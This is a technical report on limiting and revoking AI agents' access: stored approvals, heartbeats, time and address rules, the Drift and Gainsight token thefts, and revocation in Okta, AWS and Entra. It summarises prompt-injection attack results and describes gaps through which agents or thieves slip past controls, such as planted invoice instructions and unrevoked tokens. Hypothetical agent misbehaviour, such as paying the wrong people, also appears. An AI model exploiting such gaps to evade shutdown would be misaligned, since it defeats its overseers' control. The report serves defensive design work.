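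The clean split is unsurprising because the two versions differed only in withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro presents the follow-up tests as targeted checks and doesn't use them to estimate how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through PORTICO.

Other evidence suggests that leftover permissions do make attacks easier. Many coding agents ask a person before taking a risky action and can remember the answer. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight such agents and found that four store approvals as rules that allow later actions. After one ordinary task, Goose's rules covered every later action in the test that would otherwise have needed approval. After 64 tasks, the rules covered 84% of such actions for Gemini CLI, 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

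They then ran 508 attacks that used planted text to try to make an agent do something harmful. Each of six models faced the same attacks with no stored approvals and with approvals from up to 64 earlier tasks. With stored approvals, the success rate rose from zero to as much as 35.1% (for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). It stayed at or near zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action. The stored approvals let through actions that would otherwise have waited for a person's approval. The models did not become consistently more willing to do harm as approvals accumulated.

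In a test with 55 cases on three real coding agents, the average increase was 24.9 percentage points. In the larger experiment, though, an attack counted as unsuccessful if it was still waiting for someone's approval. A person who clicks "allow" without reading would let some of those attacks through, so the benefit of asking again is probably smaller in practice.

Narrower approvals made the attacks much less successful. For the four models that the attacks affected, success rates ranged from 11.4% to 35.1% when an approval covered every use of a tool. They fell to between 1.2% and 3.9% when an approval covered only the exact same resource, and to zero when it ended with the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, some attacks still succeeded under same-resource approvals because the same action can have a different effect later, for instance if somebody has changed the file it uses. Ending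 approvals with the task avoids this, but a person then has to approve the same harmless action again in every new task.

### Permission that depends on a heartbeat

A heartbeat is a short message that a system sends at regular intervals. If an agent's access depends on a heartbeat, operators can stop the agent by stopping the heartbeat, without having to get a cancellation message to every service.

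Deochake applies this to agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, and its sub-agents must include a recent one whenever they prove their identity to a service. The service checks the signature and the time without a lookup. If somebody stops the parent, the sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds. Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on a one-hour token that nobody revokes. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is only 7.5-fold.

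If a parent agent sends the heartbeat, its sub-agents will keep running as long as it does, even if it misbehaves. Deochake assumes that some other system or person will notice the misbehavior and stop the parent. For the invoice agent, the heartbeat should come from a monitoring system that checks the payments, because the agent's own program would keep sending it all night even if the agent was paying the wrong people.

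Heartbeats can also get lost. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting what agents are doing, marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. With a ten-second interval, the server would wait 25 seconds, and a company that ties access to the heartbeat has to include that wait in its worst-case delay.

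Some actions can be allowed without a heartbeat. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, always allows reversible actions. For irreversible ones, the machine running the agent needs a lease, a temporary permission that it renews by sending heartbeats. Under a similar rule, the invoice agent could still match invoices to orders after its lease ran out, but it couldn't pay them.

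The supercomputer design also allows for delays between machines, so that the coordinator never treats a lease as finished while a machine is still using it. Each machine counts its lease from when it sends the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, while the coordinator counts from when it receives the heartbeat. Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds with a three-second margin, and a heartbeat sent at 1:10:00 arrives two seconds later. The machine stops at 1:10:27, and the coordinator counts until 1:10:32.

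A lease also helps if a scheduler restarts an agent that somebody has stopped. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, rejects an expired lease from a restarted agent. The agent then has to fetch the current state of the home and ask for permission again.

### When permissions expire too soon

A permission that expires in the middle of a task can leave the task half finished. If the invoice agent pays a supplier and loses access before recording the payment, it may pay the same invoice again the next night. The program can reduce this risk by renewing its tokens before it starts each invoice. The payment service can also reject a second payment with the same invoice number.

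In one set of Santos-Grueiro's tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with a version that never withdrew permissions. Some rules ended a permission too early or gave the agent no trusted way to get it back, and some models didn't request it again. On another set of tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools, although the fixed list also let agents go beyond their task in some runs. Writing the rules also takes work, which Santos-Grueiro didn't measure.

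Short-lived tokens that depend on a person's login session don't suit tasks that take days or weeks, because the person won't stay logged in that long. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. South suggests giving the agent its own lasting identity and having it ask a person only about exceptional steps, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit. The tokens can still be short-lived, but a thief who takes over the lasting identity could keep renewing them, so the company must be able to remove that identity from every system.

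Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer. Suppose the issuer is down for ten minutes and the agents' tokens expire at evenly spread times. With 60-minute tokens, one agent in six loses access during the outage. With five-minute tokens, they all do, and if every request requires a lookup with the issuer, they all lose access immediately. If the agents normally renew their 60-minute tokens with at least ten minutes left, none loses access.

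Deochake proposes refusing access whenever the heartbeat can't get through, with backup routes and grace periods to prevent unnecessary refusals. A grace period lets a service accept a heartbeat that is slightly too old. It also gives a stopped agent more time to act, so the company has to add it to the worst case. For the invoice agent, refusing access is clearly right because late payments are easier to fix than wrong ones. Refusing access would be harder to justify for an agent that manages a city's water supply, where a sudden stop could itself cause harm.

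The other danger, which South also warns about, is that people approve renewals out of habit. Such approvals are no better than automatic renewal. If the finance manager had to approve every five-minute token during an eight-hour overnight run, one agent would need 96 approvals.

The company can avoid this by giving the token and the approval separate time limits. The invoice agent's tokens could last five minutes and renew automatically as long as the monitoring system reports nothing unusual. The manager's approval could cover one night's invoices up to a fixed total, and end at 4 a.m. even if the agent hasn't reached that total. The manager would then make one decision a day, after reviewing a list of new suppliers and unusually large invoices. If the manager forgets, the agent doesn't run that night and the suppliers get paid a day late.

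## Limiting access by time of day and location

An expiring token limits how long access lasts, but a thief who copies it can usually use it from anywhere until it expires. A context rule limits access based on circumstances, such as the time of a request or the network address it comes from. The invoice agent runs on one server and normally finishes in under two hours. It has no reason to pay anybody at noon or from another machine, so the company can allow payments only between 1 and 3 a.m. and only from that server.

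### A rule for the invoice agent

Google Cloud lets administrators write such rules as short expressions that are either true or false for each request. If the company is in Germany and its server has the public address 203.0.113.24, the rule could be:

```
inIpRange(origin.ip, ["203.0.113.24"]) &&
request.time.timeOfDay("Europe/Berlin").between("01:00:00", "03:00:00")
```

The `inIpRange` part checks whether the request came from an allowed address. The `timeOfDay` part converts the time of the request to Berlin time and checks whether it falls within the window. The `&&` means both must be true. Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* specifies that a window includes its start but not its end, so a request at exactly 1:00 passes and one at exactly 3:00 fails.

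Google calls a named rule of this kind an access level, and an administrator can make a permission depend on it. According to Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions*, permissions for any Google Cloud service can depend on the time, but access levels work only for systems behind Identity-Aware Proxy, a Google gateway. So the company would have to put its payment service behind that gateway to use this rule.

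Rules can cover more than time and place. Google Cloud's *Custom access level specification* includes the country, the agent's identifier and whether a call to a tool only reads data. The company could let the agent read orders at any hour and restrict only its payments. According to the specification, the address check produces an error if Google can't determine the address, so the company should test that the payment service then refuses the request.

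AWS offers something similar in a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against the company's rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's guide to time-based policies gives an example that allows refunds only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. every day. AWS's ordinary permission rules are less suitable for a nightly window because they require a full date and time (*IAM JSON policy elements*). They can easily express "until 30 June", but not "every night from 1 to 3".

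### Checking at login or at every request

A time window ends access on schedule only if something checks the time at every request. Suppose the issuer checks the time when it hands out a token, but the payment service never does. If the window closes at 3:00 a.m. and the invoice agent gets a 60-minute token at 2:55, it can keep paying until 3:55. At one €4,200 payment a minute, it would make 55 payments after the window closed, for a total of €231,000.

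Shorter-lived tokens reduce the overrun. With five-minute tokens, the agent would lose access by 3:05. An issuer could also set the last token to expire when the window closes, which would remove the overrun without changing the payment service.

Refresh tokens can make the gap much larger. The identity company Okta says in its support pages that it checks the network address only when a user first logs in. It doesn't check again when the token is refreshed, which Okta describes as expected behaviour. In its example, a user logs in through a company's private network and then disconnects, and the application keeps getting new tokens from the user's home address. An agent that logged in from an allowed server could presumably keep refreshing its token after moving to another machine.

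Okta's time rules may also let an agent refresh its token outside permitted hours. Okta's *Create Authentication Policy with Time Restriction* states that Okta evaluates the rules during authentication to the application. A company that relies on them should test whether a refresh still works after the permitted hours end.

In January, Farooque (2026) wrote in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* that Entra's policies for agent identities could block an agent outright or because of its risk level, but could not use location.

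| System | Nightly window | Network address | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Yes, in local time | Yes, behind Identity-Aware Proxy | At every request |
| AWS | Yes, at the agent gateway, in UTC only | Yes, in ordinary permission rules | At every request |
| Okta | Yes | Yes | At login; refreshes skip the address check |
| Entra, for agent identities (January 2026) | No | No | When it issues a token |

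### What a nightly window gains

If the invoice agent's credential works for only two hours a night, a thief who steals it at a random moment has a 1 in 12 chance of being able to use it immediately. Otherwise the thief has to wait up to 22 hours.

The company gains from this wait only if it notices the theft in the meantime. If somebody steals the credential at 9 a.m. and the company revokes it at 5 p.m., the thief gets nothing. If it doesn't, a thief who knows the agent's schedule can wait until 1:30 a.m., and a minute of access may be enough to do the damage. So cutting the usable hours by 92% doesn't necessarily cut losses by the same proportion.

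Refused requests are useful as a warning. If a request arrives with the agent's credential at noon, outside its permitted hours, either the schedule has gone wrong or somebody has stolen the credential. An alert on the first refusal could give the company more than twelve hours to act before the window opens again.

The window does not stop misbehaviour while it is open. When the invoice agent starts paying the wrong people at 1:10 a.m., every request passes because it comes from the usual server at the usual time. The rule still ends the run at 3:00 a.m., even if nobody has noticed, which limits the loss to 110 payments, or €462,000. Without the rule, an agent that kept going until staff arrived at 9 a.m. could make 470 payments, worth €1.974 million.

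The hours may also be a poor choice. Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* recommends business hours partly because harmful changes are more likely to go unnoticed at other times. By that reasoning, 1 to 3 a.m. is about the worst time to pay invoices. The agent could match invoices to orders overnight and pay them between 10 a.m. and noon on weekdays, when the finance staff could spot a mistake. The payment window would be open 10 hours a week, or about 6% of the time.

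A rule that depends on earlier events can catch some mistakes that a time window can't. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the previous hour. A similar rule for the invoice agent could require a recent approval for each payment to a new supplier.

There is little direct evidence that time-of-day rules prevent harm. Oracle gives a reason for using them but no measurements. Yankulin's *Generosity Under Conditions*, a Google guide that also covers limits on agents' tools, includes a weekday rule as an example but does not test it. Researchers have studied temporal role-based access control, in which a role becomes active and inactive on a schedule, since around 2000. Their work mainly covers how to define such rules and keep them consistent, not how many attacks they stop. The case for a nightly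 window therefore rests mostly on arithmetic. Two large thefts in 2025 provide better evidence for rules on network addresses.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. It connects to its customers' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports the company's account of the findings of an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing program code. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into the systems that Drift ran on AWS and took Drift customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account or the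 AWS systems, or why the tokens were there.

From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, traced some of their queries. These counted the records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and retrieved details of users and cases. The thieves then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and other credentials that might get them into more systems. They also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

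Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Google revoked the email tokens separately.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had publicly confirmed by September that the breach affected them. The true number of victims is probably between the two.

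Okta, which also used Drift, reports in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that somebody tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system and failed. Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from listed IP addresses, and the attempt came from an unlisted one. Okta calls this restriction the single most important control that prevented a breach.

The rule worked without anyone knowing about the theft. Revocation came too late for many other customers, but Okta's restriction was already in place at the first attempt. The service also applied the check when the thieves presented the token. A rule that covered only logins through Okta's own issuer would not have helped, because the thieves did not need to log in there.

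Speed also mattered. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two victims that used monitoring software from Darktrace, where Foulger works. At one, the thieves logged in through Drift, ran their queries, started a data job and sent a request to delete it, all within a minute. The software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person to confirm, and even an alert employee would have struggled to stop the theft in that time.

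### The Gainsight thefts

A similar theft followed in late 2025 through Gainsight, whose customer-management software also connects to Salesforce. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Gainsight was itself a victim of the Drift thefts. That doesn't prove that one theft led to the other.

According to Recorded Future's *The Salesforce-Gainsight Security Incident*, on 19 November Salesforce noticed suspicious requests coming through Gainsight's applications from addresses not on the allowed list. Salesforce revoked Gainsight's tokens and restricted its connections. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told firms in its *Cybersecurity Alert* to check their records from 23 October onwards, so the thieves may have had access for almost four weeks.

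Salesforce first identified three affected customers and later added more without publishing a total, according to Kudelski Security. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) suggests the thieves had tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says its controls protected it again.

Before the attacks, both Drift and Gainsight had published the IP addresses they used, so their customers could have set up the same restriction. This would still have taken some work. Okta had to send all its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed addresses before it could limit Salesforce access to those addresses.

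Okta reported these successes itself, and it sells identity products, including some of the controls it recommends. The accounts are still fairly convincing, because the mechanism is simple and other investigators found the same pattern of requests from unfamiliar addresses. But nobody has published how many of the victims had address rules, so we can't tell from these cases how often such rules fail.

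Both cases also involve thieves. Drift's chat agent did nothing wrong, and the thieves used its tokens from their own machines. If the agent itself had started copying customer records while running on Drift's usual servers, Okta's address rule would have allowed it.

### Tying a token to a key

A company can also tie a token to a cryptographic key. Okta recommends a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which makes a stolen token useless without the matching key.

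The agent's program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the issuer when it asks for a token. The issuer ties the token to that public key. For every request, the program uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the time and the address of the service. The service refuses the request if the signature doesn't match the key tied to the token. Mutual TLS, an older method, does much the same with a certificate that the program presents when it opens the connection.

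A key-bound token suits agents without a fixed address, such as those that a cloud provider moves between servers, but a thief who also steals the private key can use the token. The Drift thieves got into the systems that held the tokens, and if the private keys had been stored there, the thieves could have taken both. The company should therefore keep the key in a separate signing service or in hardware that never releases it.

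A separate signing service could also work as part of the kill switch. If the invoice agent needs a new signature for each payment, the company can stop the payments by stopping the signing service from issuing signatures, even while the agent's token is still valid. This works only if the payment service requires a recent signature. It also adds a step to every request and another system that can fail.

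The table compares the three methods, assuming that the service checks every request and the thief has the token but not the key:

| What happens | Nightly window | Address rule | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the token from another machine at noon | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| A thief uses it from another machine at 2 a.m. | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| A thief sends it through the agent's server at 2 a.m. | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, unless the thief can get the server to sign |
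| The agent pays the wrong people at 1:10 a.m. | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent is still paying at 3:01 a.m. | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

### When a thief has an allowed address

An address rule depends on an accurate list of allowed addresses. Many agents run on rented servers, and a cloud provider may give them a different address each time they start. An administrator who gets tired of updating the list might allow the provider's whole range, which would also admit anyone else who rents a server there. Larsen and colleagues list 20 addresses that the Drift thieves used. Eighteen belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, but the other two belonged to the cloud providers AWS and DigitalOcean.

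The company can pay for a fixed address that nobody else uses. Google also offers a more specific check, which accepts an agent's request only if it comes from a network in the same cloud project as the agent's identity, so a request from another Google Cloud customer's network would fail.

Neither measure stops a thief who sends requests through an allowed machine. The Drift thieves had access to the company's systems on AWS. If they had sent their requests from there, using an address that Drift had published, Okta's rule might well have accepted them. An attacker can also plant instructions in an invoice that get the agent to make the request itself, from the right server, at the right time and with the right key.

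Address rules can also block requests that the company wants to allow. At AWS, when a program downloads an encrypted file, the storage service requests the key from another AWS service on the program's behalf. AWS warns that an address rule may block this second request, and gives an exception that fixes the problem. These rules also work only with public source addresses. AWS notes that requests through a private connection called a VPC endpoint don't include the source address, so the company has to test how its rule handles them.

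### Time zones and clock changes

AWS's gateway and Oracle's rules use only UTC, the international reference time, which doesn't change in summer. In winter, Berlin is an hour ahead of UTC, so the invoice agent's window of 1 to 3 a.m. is set as midnight to 2:00 UTC. In summer, Berlin is two hours ahead, and the same rule allows payments from 2 to 4 a.m. local time. The agent would start at 1 a.m. and fail for an hour, then keep its access an hour longer than the company intended. Oracle tells administrators to update such rules whenever the clocks change.

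The correct summer window, from 23:00 to 1:00 UTC, crosses midnight, so the administrator has to join its two limits with "or". AWS's example joins them with "and". A rule in that form would never allow a payment, because no time of day is both after 23:00 and before 1:00.

Google's rules can use local time, which avoids the twice-yearly update, but the window still changes length on the nights the clocks change. In March, German clocks jump from 2 to 3 a.m., so the invoice agent's window lasts only an hour. In October, the hour from 2 to 3 a.m. happens twice, so the window lasts three hours, long enough for 60 more payments. Turnkey's *Gating when a policy is active*, a guide to rules for signing digital payments, uses a start time and a duration instead. Its windows always last the same length of time, but on those nights they end an hour earlier or later than usual.

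A small mistake in a time rule can give an agent an extra hour of access every night. Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* warns that a rule allowing hours up to and including 17 lasts until 17:59, because the hour is still 17. If the company wrote the invoice rule this way with a limit of 3, the agent could pay invoices until 3:59.

Clocks may also disagree slightly. Oracle advises allowing for a five-minute difference between the time on a request and the time its system checks the request. A company that needs payments to stop by 3:00 could end access at 2:55.

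A rule that allows something at certain hours doesn't necessarily forbid it at others. In Turnkey's system, a rule has no effect outside its time window, so another rule can still allow the request. If the invoice agent already has permission to pay at any time, adding a permission limited to a nightly window changes nothing until somebody removes the older one.

### Missing rules and work outside the window

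Many services can't limit access by time or network address. Okta wants to restrict all its outside applications by address but finds that many providers don't support it. Okta's own Access Gateway has no built-in time restriction, so Okta tells administrators to write a custom rule. A company can put a gateway with its own time and address rules in front of these services, provided it closes every route around the gateway.

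Sometimes the agent has to work outside its permitted hours. If the accounting database is down until 5 a.m., the company must either wait until the next night or let the agent run during the day. An administrator in a hurry might delete the time limit and forget to restore it.

A temporary permission is safer. Google's guide shows how to grant one that ends at a set date and time, with emergency work as an example. The company could let the invoice agent pay until 2 p.m. that day and leave the nightly rule unchanged. As with the other controls, the agent must not be able to grant this permission itself.

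The company should also be careful about applying the same rules to its administrators. If they can log in only from the office during the day, an administrator called at 1:10 a.m. can't disable the agent from home. At least two people need to be able to log in at any hour from outside the office, using a hardware key or similar protection instead of the address rule.

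## Revoking access and confirming that every service obeys

The administrator who answers the phone at 1:10 a.m. has to cut off the agent's login, permissions and tokens, and the order matters:

1. Block new logins and renewals, so that the agent can't get another token.
2. Deny its permissions at each service, which can also stop tokens that nobody is able to revoke.
3. Invalidate the tokens it already holds.
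4. Check that every service now refuses its requests.

### Why the login goes before the tokens

Suppose the administrator starts with the tokens instead. The invoice agent got a one-hour token at 1:00, and the payment service checks every token with the issuer. At 1:10 the administrator revokes the token, and the service refuses the next payment. The agent's program responds as it would to an expired token, logging in again and getting a new one a second later. The administrator disables the login at 1:12 but doesn't revoke the new token, which works until 2:10, ten minutes after the old one would have expired.

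Microsoft says that when a service using Entra's continuous checks refuses a revoked token, it sends back a message that makes the program skip its stored tokens and ask Entra for a new one. If the agent was acting for a person, Entra then asks that person to log in again. An agent with its own credentials gets a new token without anyone's help, unless somebody has already blocked the agent.

The same problem can arise when an administrator marks an application as compromised. The Office 365 for IT Pros article *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that Microsoft Entra then revokes the application's access, but that blocking new sign-ins requires a separate policy, as it does for agents.

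The first two steps can happen in either order, or at the same time if different people hold the controls. While €4,200 is leaving every minute, the administrator could reasonably start with the payment permission, but still has to disable the login before revoking the tokens.

Blocking the login means blocking every way of getting a new token, including the agent's user account and its refresh tokens. Microsoft notes that its blocking policies don't apply when a blueprint gets a token to create new agents, so a policy that applies only to the invoice agent wouldn't cover a second agent created later.

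A "disable" button or command may also leave active sessions running. Microsoft's *Disable an agent* describes a command for agents on its Azure AI platform that prevents new sessions but lets active ones finish.

A block may also take time to reach all of the issuer's servers, and the agent could get one last token in the meantime. The third step is therefore worth repeating a minute or two later.

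### How a revocation reaches a service

OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program can tell the issuer that it no longer needs one. Under the draft that Lodderstedt edited, the issuer first checks the program's credentials, then checks that the token belongs to that program, and refuses the request if either check fails.

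This works better when a program is giving up its own token than when an administrator has to revoke one in an emergency. The administrator may not have a copy of the token, and the request may need the credentials that the first step disabled. Most administrators will probably have to use the issuer's administration tools instead.

Even a successful revocation request reaches only the issuer. API Evangelist (2026) points out that a service needs newer information than a self-contained token holds in order to refuse it. The service can ask the issuer for that information, or the issuer can send it.

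In a token lookup, a service asks the issuer about a token. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised the question and the answer, which includes whether the token is still active, what it permits, who authorised it and which program received it. The guide *Token Introspection Endpoint* warns that attackers could use an unprotected lookup service to search for valid tokens, so the issuer should require services to authenticate or accept lookups only from internal servers.

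The OpenID Foundation has two related specifications for notifying services that access has been revoked. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) covers how an issuer delivers security events to services, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked". The issuer can push an event to the service as soon as it happens or hold it until the service asks for it (polling). Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested both methods in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* and found that each can work, but that successful delivery doesn't prove that access has ended.

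*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that makes an issuer revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login, so the administrator would not have to find each token. A security tool could send the request automatically. This could cancel the tokens the invoice agent holds for the finance manager, but the manager would also have to log in again. It is less clear whether the request would cover tokens the agent gets under its own identity.

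The proposal also lets the issuer send a notice when it has finished. According to Liu and colleagues, this notice covers the issuer's own work and doesn't require confirmation from the gateways that enforce the revocation. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing as a standard, so a company can't assume that its issuer supports it.

### Okta: it depends on the gateway

In March, Okta (2026) announced a "kill switch" that could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. Okta's support page describes a more limited process, in which an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the associated authorisation server by hand. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or somebody explicitly revokes them.

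Disabling the authorisation server would presumably also stop any other software that gets its tokens from it. If the invoice agent and the payroll system use the same server, the administrator faces the same choice as with a shared account.

This has since changed for agents that use Okta's Agent Gateway. In July, Okta (2026) was offering the gateway only as a research release. Okta released a "Runtime Kill Switch" for it on 2 December, according to *Okta Identity Engine Updates & Release Notes* (2026) from Releasebot, which republishes software companies' announcements. When an administrator deactivates an agent, the gateway stops accepting its requests, usually within seconds. The release is for Okta's preview systems, which normally get new features before its production systems.

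Okta's documentation confirms that the gateway also refuses tokens that haven't expired, and that a reactivated agent has to log in again. Requests that bypass the gateway still seem to follow the older rule. So the new switch would stop the invoice agent from using the accounting database through the gateway, but the agent could still pay people if the payment service accepts its token directly.

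Deactivating an agent in Okta also leaves its credentials unchanged. Administrators can disable them separately, but they can't deactivate an agent's only public key. If a thief has the matching private key, the company has to add a new key before it can deactivate the old one.

### AWS: sessions that start too late

When an administrator presses the "revoke active sessions" button for a role, AWS applies a rule that refuses any session started before a cut-off about 30 seconds after the press, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The 30 seconds allow for the time the rule takes to spread through AWS's systems.

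If the administrator presses the button at 1:10:00, the rule covers a new session if the agent takes up the role again at 1:10:20, but not if it does so at 1:10:40, and that later session can last for an hour by default. Pressing the button again moves the cut-off forward, but the agent can start another session. The administrator should therefore remove the agent's right to take up the role before pressing the button.

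If only the invoice agent uses a role, denying all permissions without a cut-off is simpler. The cut-off is more useful if several people or programs share a role and one set of credentials has leaked. Everyone loses access, but legitimate users can get it back by starting new sessions. AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work.

The button doesn't work everywhere:

- Long-term access keys don't carry the issue time that the rule checks, so the rule doesn't affect them.
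- Nobody can revoke sessions of service-linked roles, which belong to AWS's own services.
- If a role comes from IAM Identity Center, AWS's system for managing staff access, an administrator has to revoke its sessions there.

AWS's command-line program stores credentials until they expire and may keep using them after AWS has started refusing them. Legitimate users have to delete the stored copy to regain access. An agent that uses this program might also stay locked out because of its stored credentials, even though its login still works, and an administrator could easily mistake that for a successful shutdown.

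### Entra: revocation by event

*Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a study by the German security company ERNW, reports that Entra supports neither the standard revocation request nor token lookups, and that Microsoft thinks a lookup at every request would take too many resources at its scale. Entra instead uses continuous access evaluation (CAE), which is based on CAEP. Entra sends participating services an event when somebody disables or deletes a user, changes the user's password, turns on multifactor authentication for the user or revokes all the user's refresh tokens. It also sends one when it detects a high risk that someone has taken over the account.

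Microsoft aims to enforce these events in near real time but warns that enforcement can take up to 15 minutes. With this enforcement in place, it lets tokens last up to 28 hours, reasoning that shorter lifetimes made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk. An event can end access before the token expires, but only if the service receives it.

Changes to blocking policies and group membership can take up to a day to apply, although Microsoft has reduced the delay to two hours in some cases. An administrator who responds to the 1:10 call by writing a new policy may therefore have to wait for it to take effect. If the change has to apply immediately, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions as well.

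The invoice agent has three kinds of tokens, and CAE may treat each differently:

- **Tokens for the finance manager's mailbox.** These depend on events about the manager. Disabling the agent isn't on Microsoft's list of such events, so the company may also have to end the manager's sessions to stop the agent from reading the mailbox quickly.
- **Tokens for the agent's own identity.** Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers programs with their own identities, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud data. The events are disabling or deleting the program's identity and a high risk rating. The program has to opt in, and managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft looks after, aren't covered.
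- **Tokens for the agent's user account.** Events about users presumably apply, but Microsoft's general guide doesn't mention agents' accounts.

The guide to workload identities doesn't mention agent identities either. Microsoft logs the creation of an agent identity as the creation of a service principal, the type of identity the guide covers, so CAE may well work for agents that call Microsoft Graph. The company should test this. CAE wouldn't help with the payment service in any case, because that isn't part of Microsoft Graph.

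Coverage is also narrow among Microsoft's own services. ERNW requested CAE tokens for hundreds of them, and only 33 of the 740 tokens it could read carried the marker for CAE support. Exchange, SharePoint, Teams, Power BI and Azure DevOps support it. ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Storage, Key Vault (which stores passwords and keys) or Azure Resource Manager (which controls a customer's cloud systems). Suppliers outside Microsoft can't add support because there is no public interface for it. The only alternative is to send traffic through a separate Microsoft network product.

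A program can request either an ordinary token or one that responds to events. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications request ordinary tokens for services that support CAE. A thief with a stolen refresh token could deliberately do the same, and the resulting access token would typically work for 60 to 90 minutes.

CAE was fairly fast where it worked. ERNW triggered each type of event three times and tried the old token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Services blocked requests from a forbidden network address immediately. Three attempts are too few to establish a worst case, so a company should still plan for the 15 minutes that Microsoft states.

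Only 7 of the 33 services issued 28-hour tokens. A company can avoid them by setting a rule for how often users have to sign in, which ERNW found returns token lifetimes to 60 to 90 minutes. This seems worth doing for any agent that acts on a person's behalf, because the tokens then expire sooner, which limits the damage if an event gets lost.

Office 365 for IT Pros had called CAE valuable in its article on risky applications, but ERNW's results also changed its view. Its later article, *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), gives a considerably less favourable account of CAE than Microsoft does. In the publication's own small organisation, CAE tokens appeared in 38 sign-ins over 30 days, 37 of them to SharePoint or an administration site.

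| Product | What stops new tokens | What happens to existing tokens | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta without its gateway | Disabling the agent's record, application and authorisation server | They work until expiry unless somebody revokes them | Existing tokens at services that check only the signature |
| Okta with Agent Gateway | Deactivating the agent | The gateway refuses them, usually within seconds | Requests that go around the gateway |
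| AWS | Removing the agent's right to take up the role | AWS refuses those from before the cut-off | Later sessions and long-term keys |
| Entra with CAE | Disabling the agent identity | Participating services refuse them, normally within 15 minutes | Ordinary tokens and services without CAE |

### Calculating the remaining exposure

After the administrator blocks the login, the agent keeps its access to a service until its token expires or the service enforces the revocation, whichever comes first. The agent has lost all its access only when this has happened at every service. If L is the remaining life of the token at a service and D is the time until that service enforces the revocation, the remaining exposure E is:

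```
E = the largest value of min(L, D) over all services
```

Suppose the invoice agent got its tokens at 1:00, and at 1:10 the administrator disables its login and ends the finance manager's sessions. The mail service issued a 28-hour token and enforces the revocation after five minutes. The gateway to the accounting database refuses the agent after ten seconds. The payment service checks only the signature and reads the agent's permissions from its one-hour token, so it never enforces the revocation.

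| Service | Remaining token life (L) | Time until enforcement (D) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 27 hours 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Accounting database | 50 minutes | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Payments | 50 minutes | Never | 50 minutes |

The exposure is 50 minutes. At one payment a minute, the agent could still pay out €210,000, even though two of the three services cut it off within five minutes. Sending events to the mail service faster wouldn't shorten the exposure. If the payment service looked up each token instead, it would refuse the next payment, and the exposure would fall to the mail service's five minutes. Five-minute payment tokens would also reduce the exposure to five minutes, but the agent could still make about five payments.

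If the mail service's event gets lost, the 28-hour token works until 5 a.m. the next day, and the exposure rises from 50 minutes to almost 28 hours. With a one-hour token, the exposure would stay at 50 minutes.

The formula assumes that the agent can't get another token after 1:10. If the block on its login takes effect after 30 seconds, the agent could get a new one-hour token just before then and keep making payments for about 60 and a half minutes. An API key that never expires makes L unlimited, so the exposure lasts until somebody changes the key or blocks the agent at the service, and it has no limit if nobody knows about the key.

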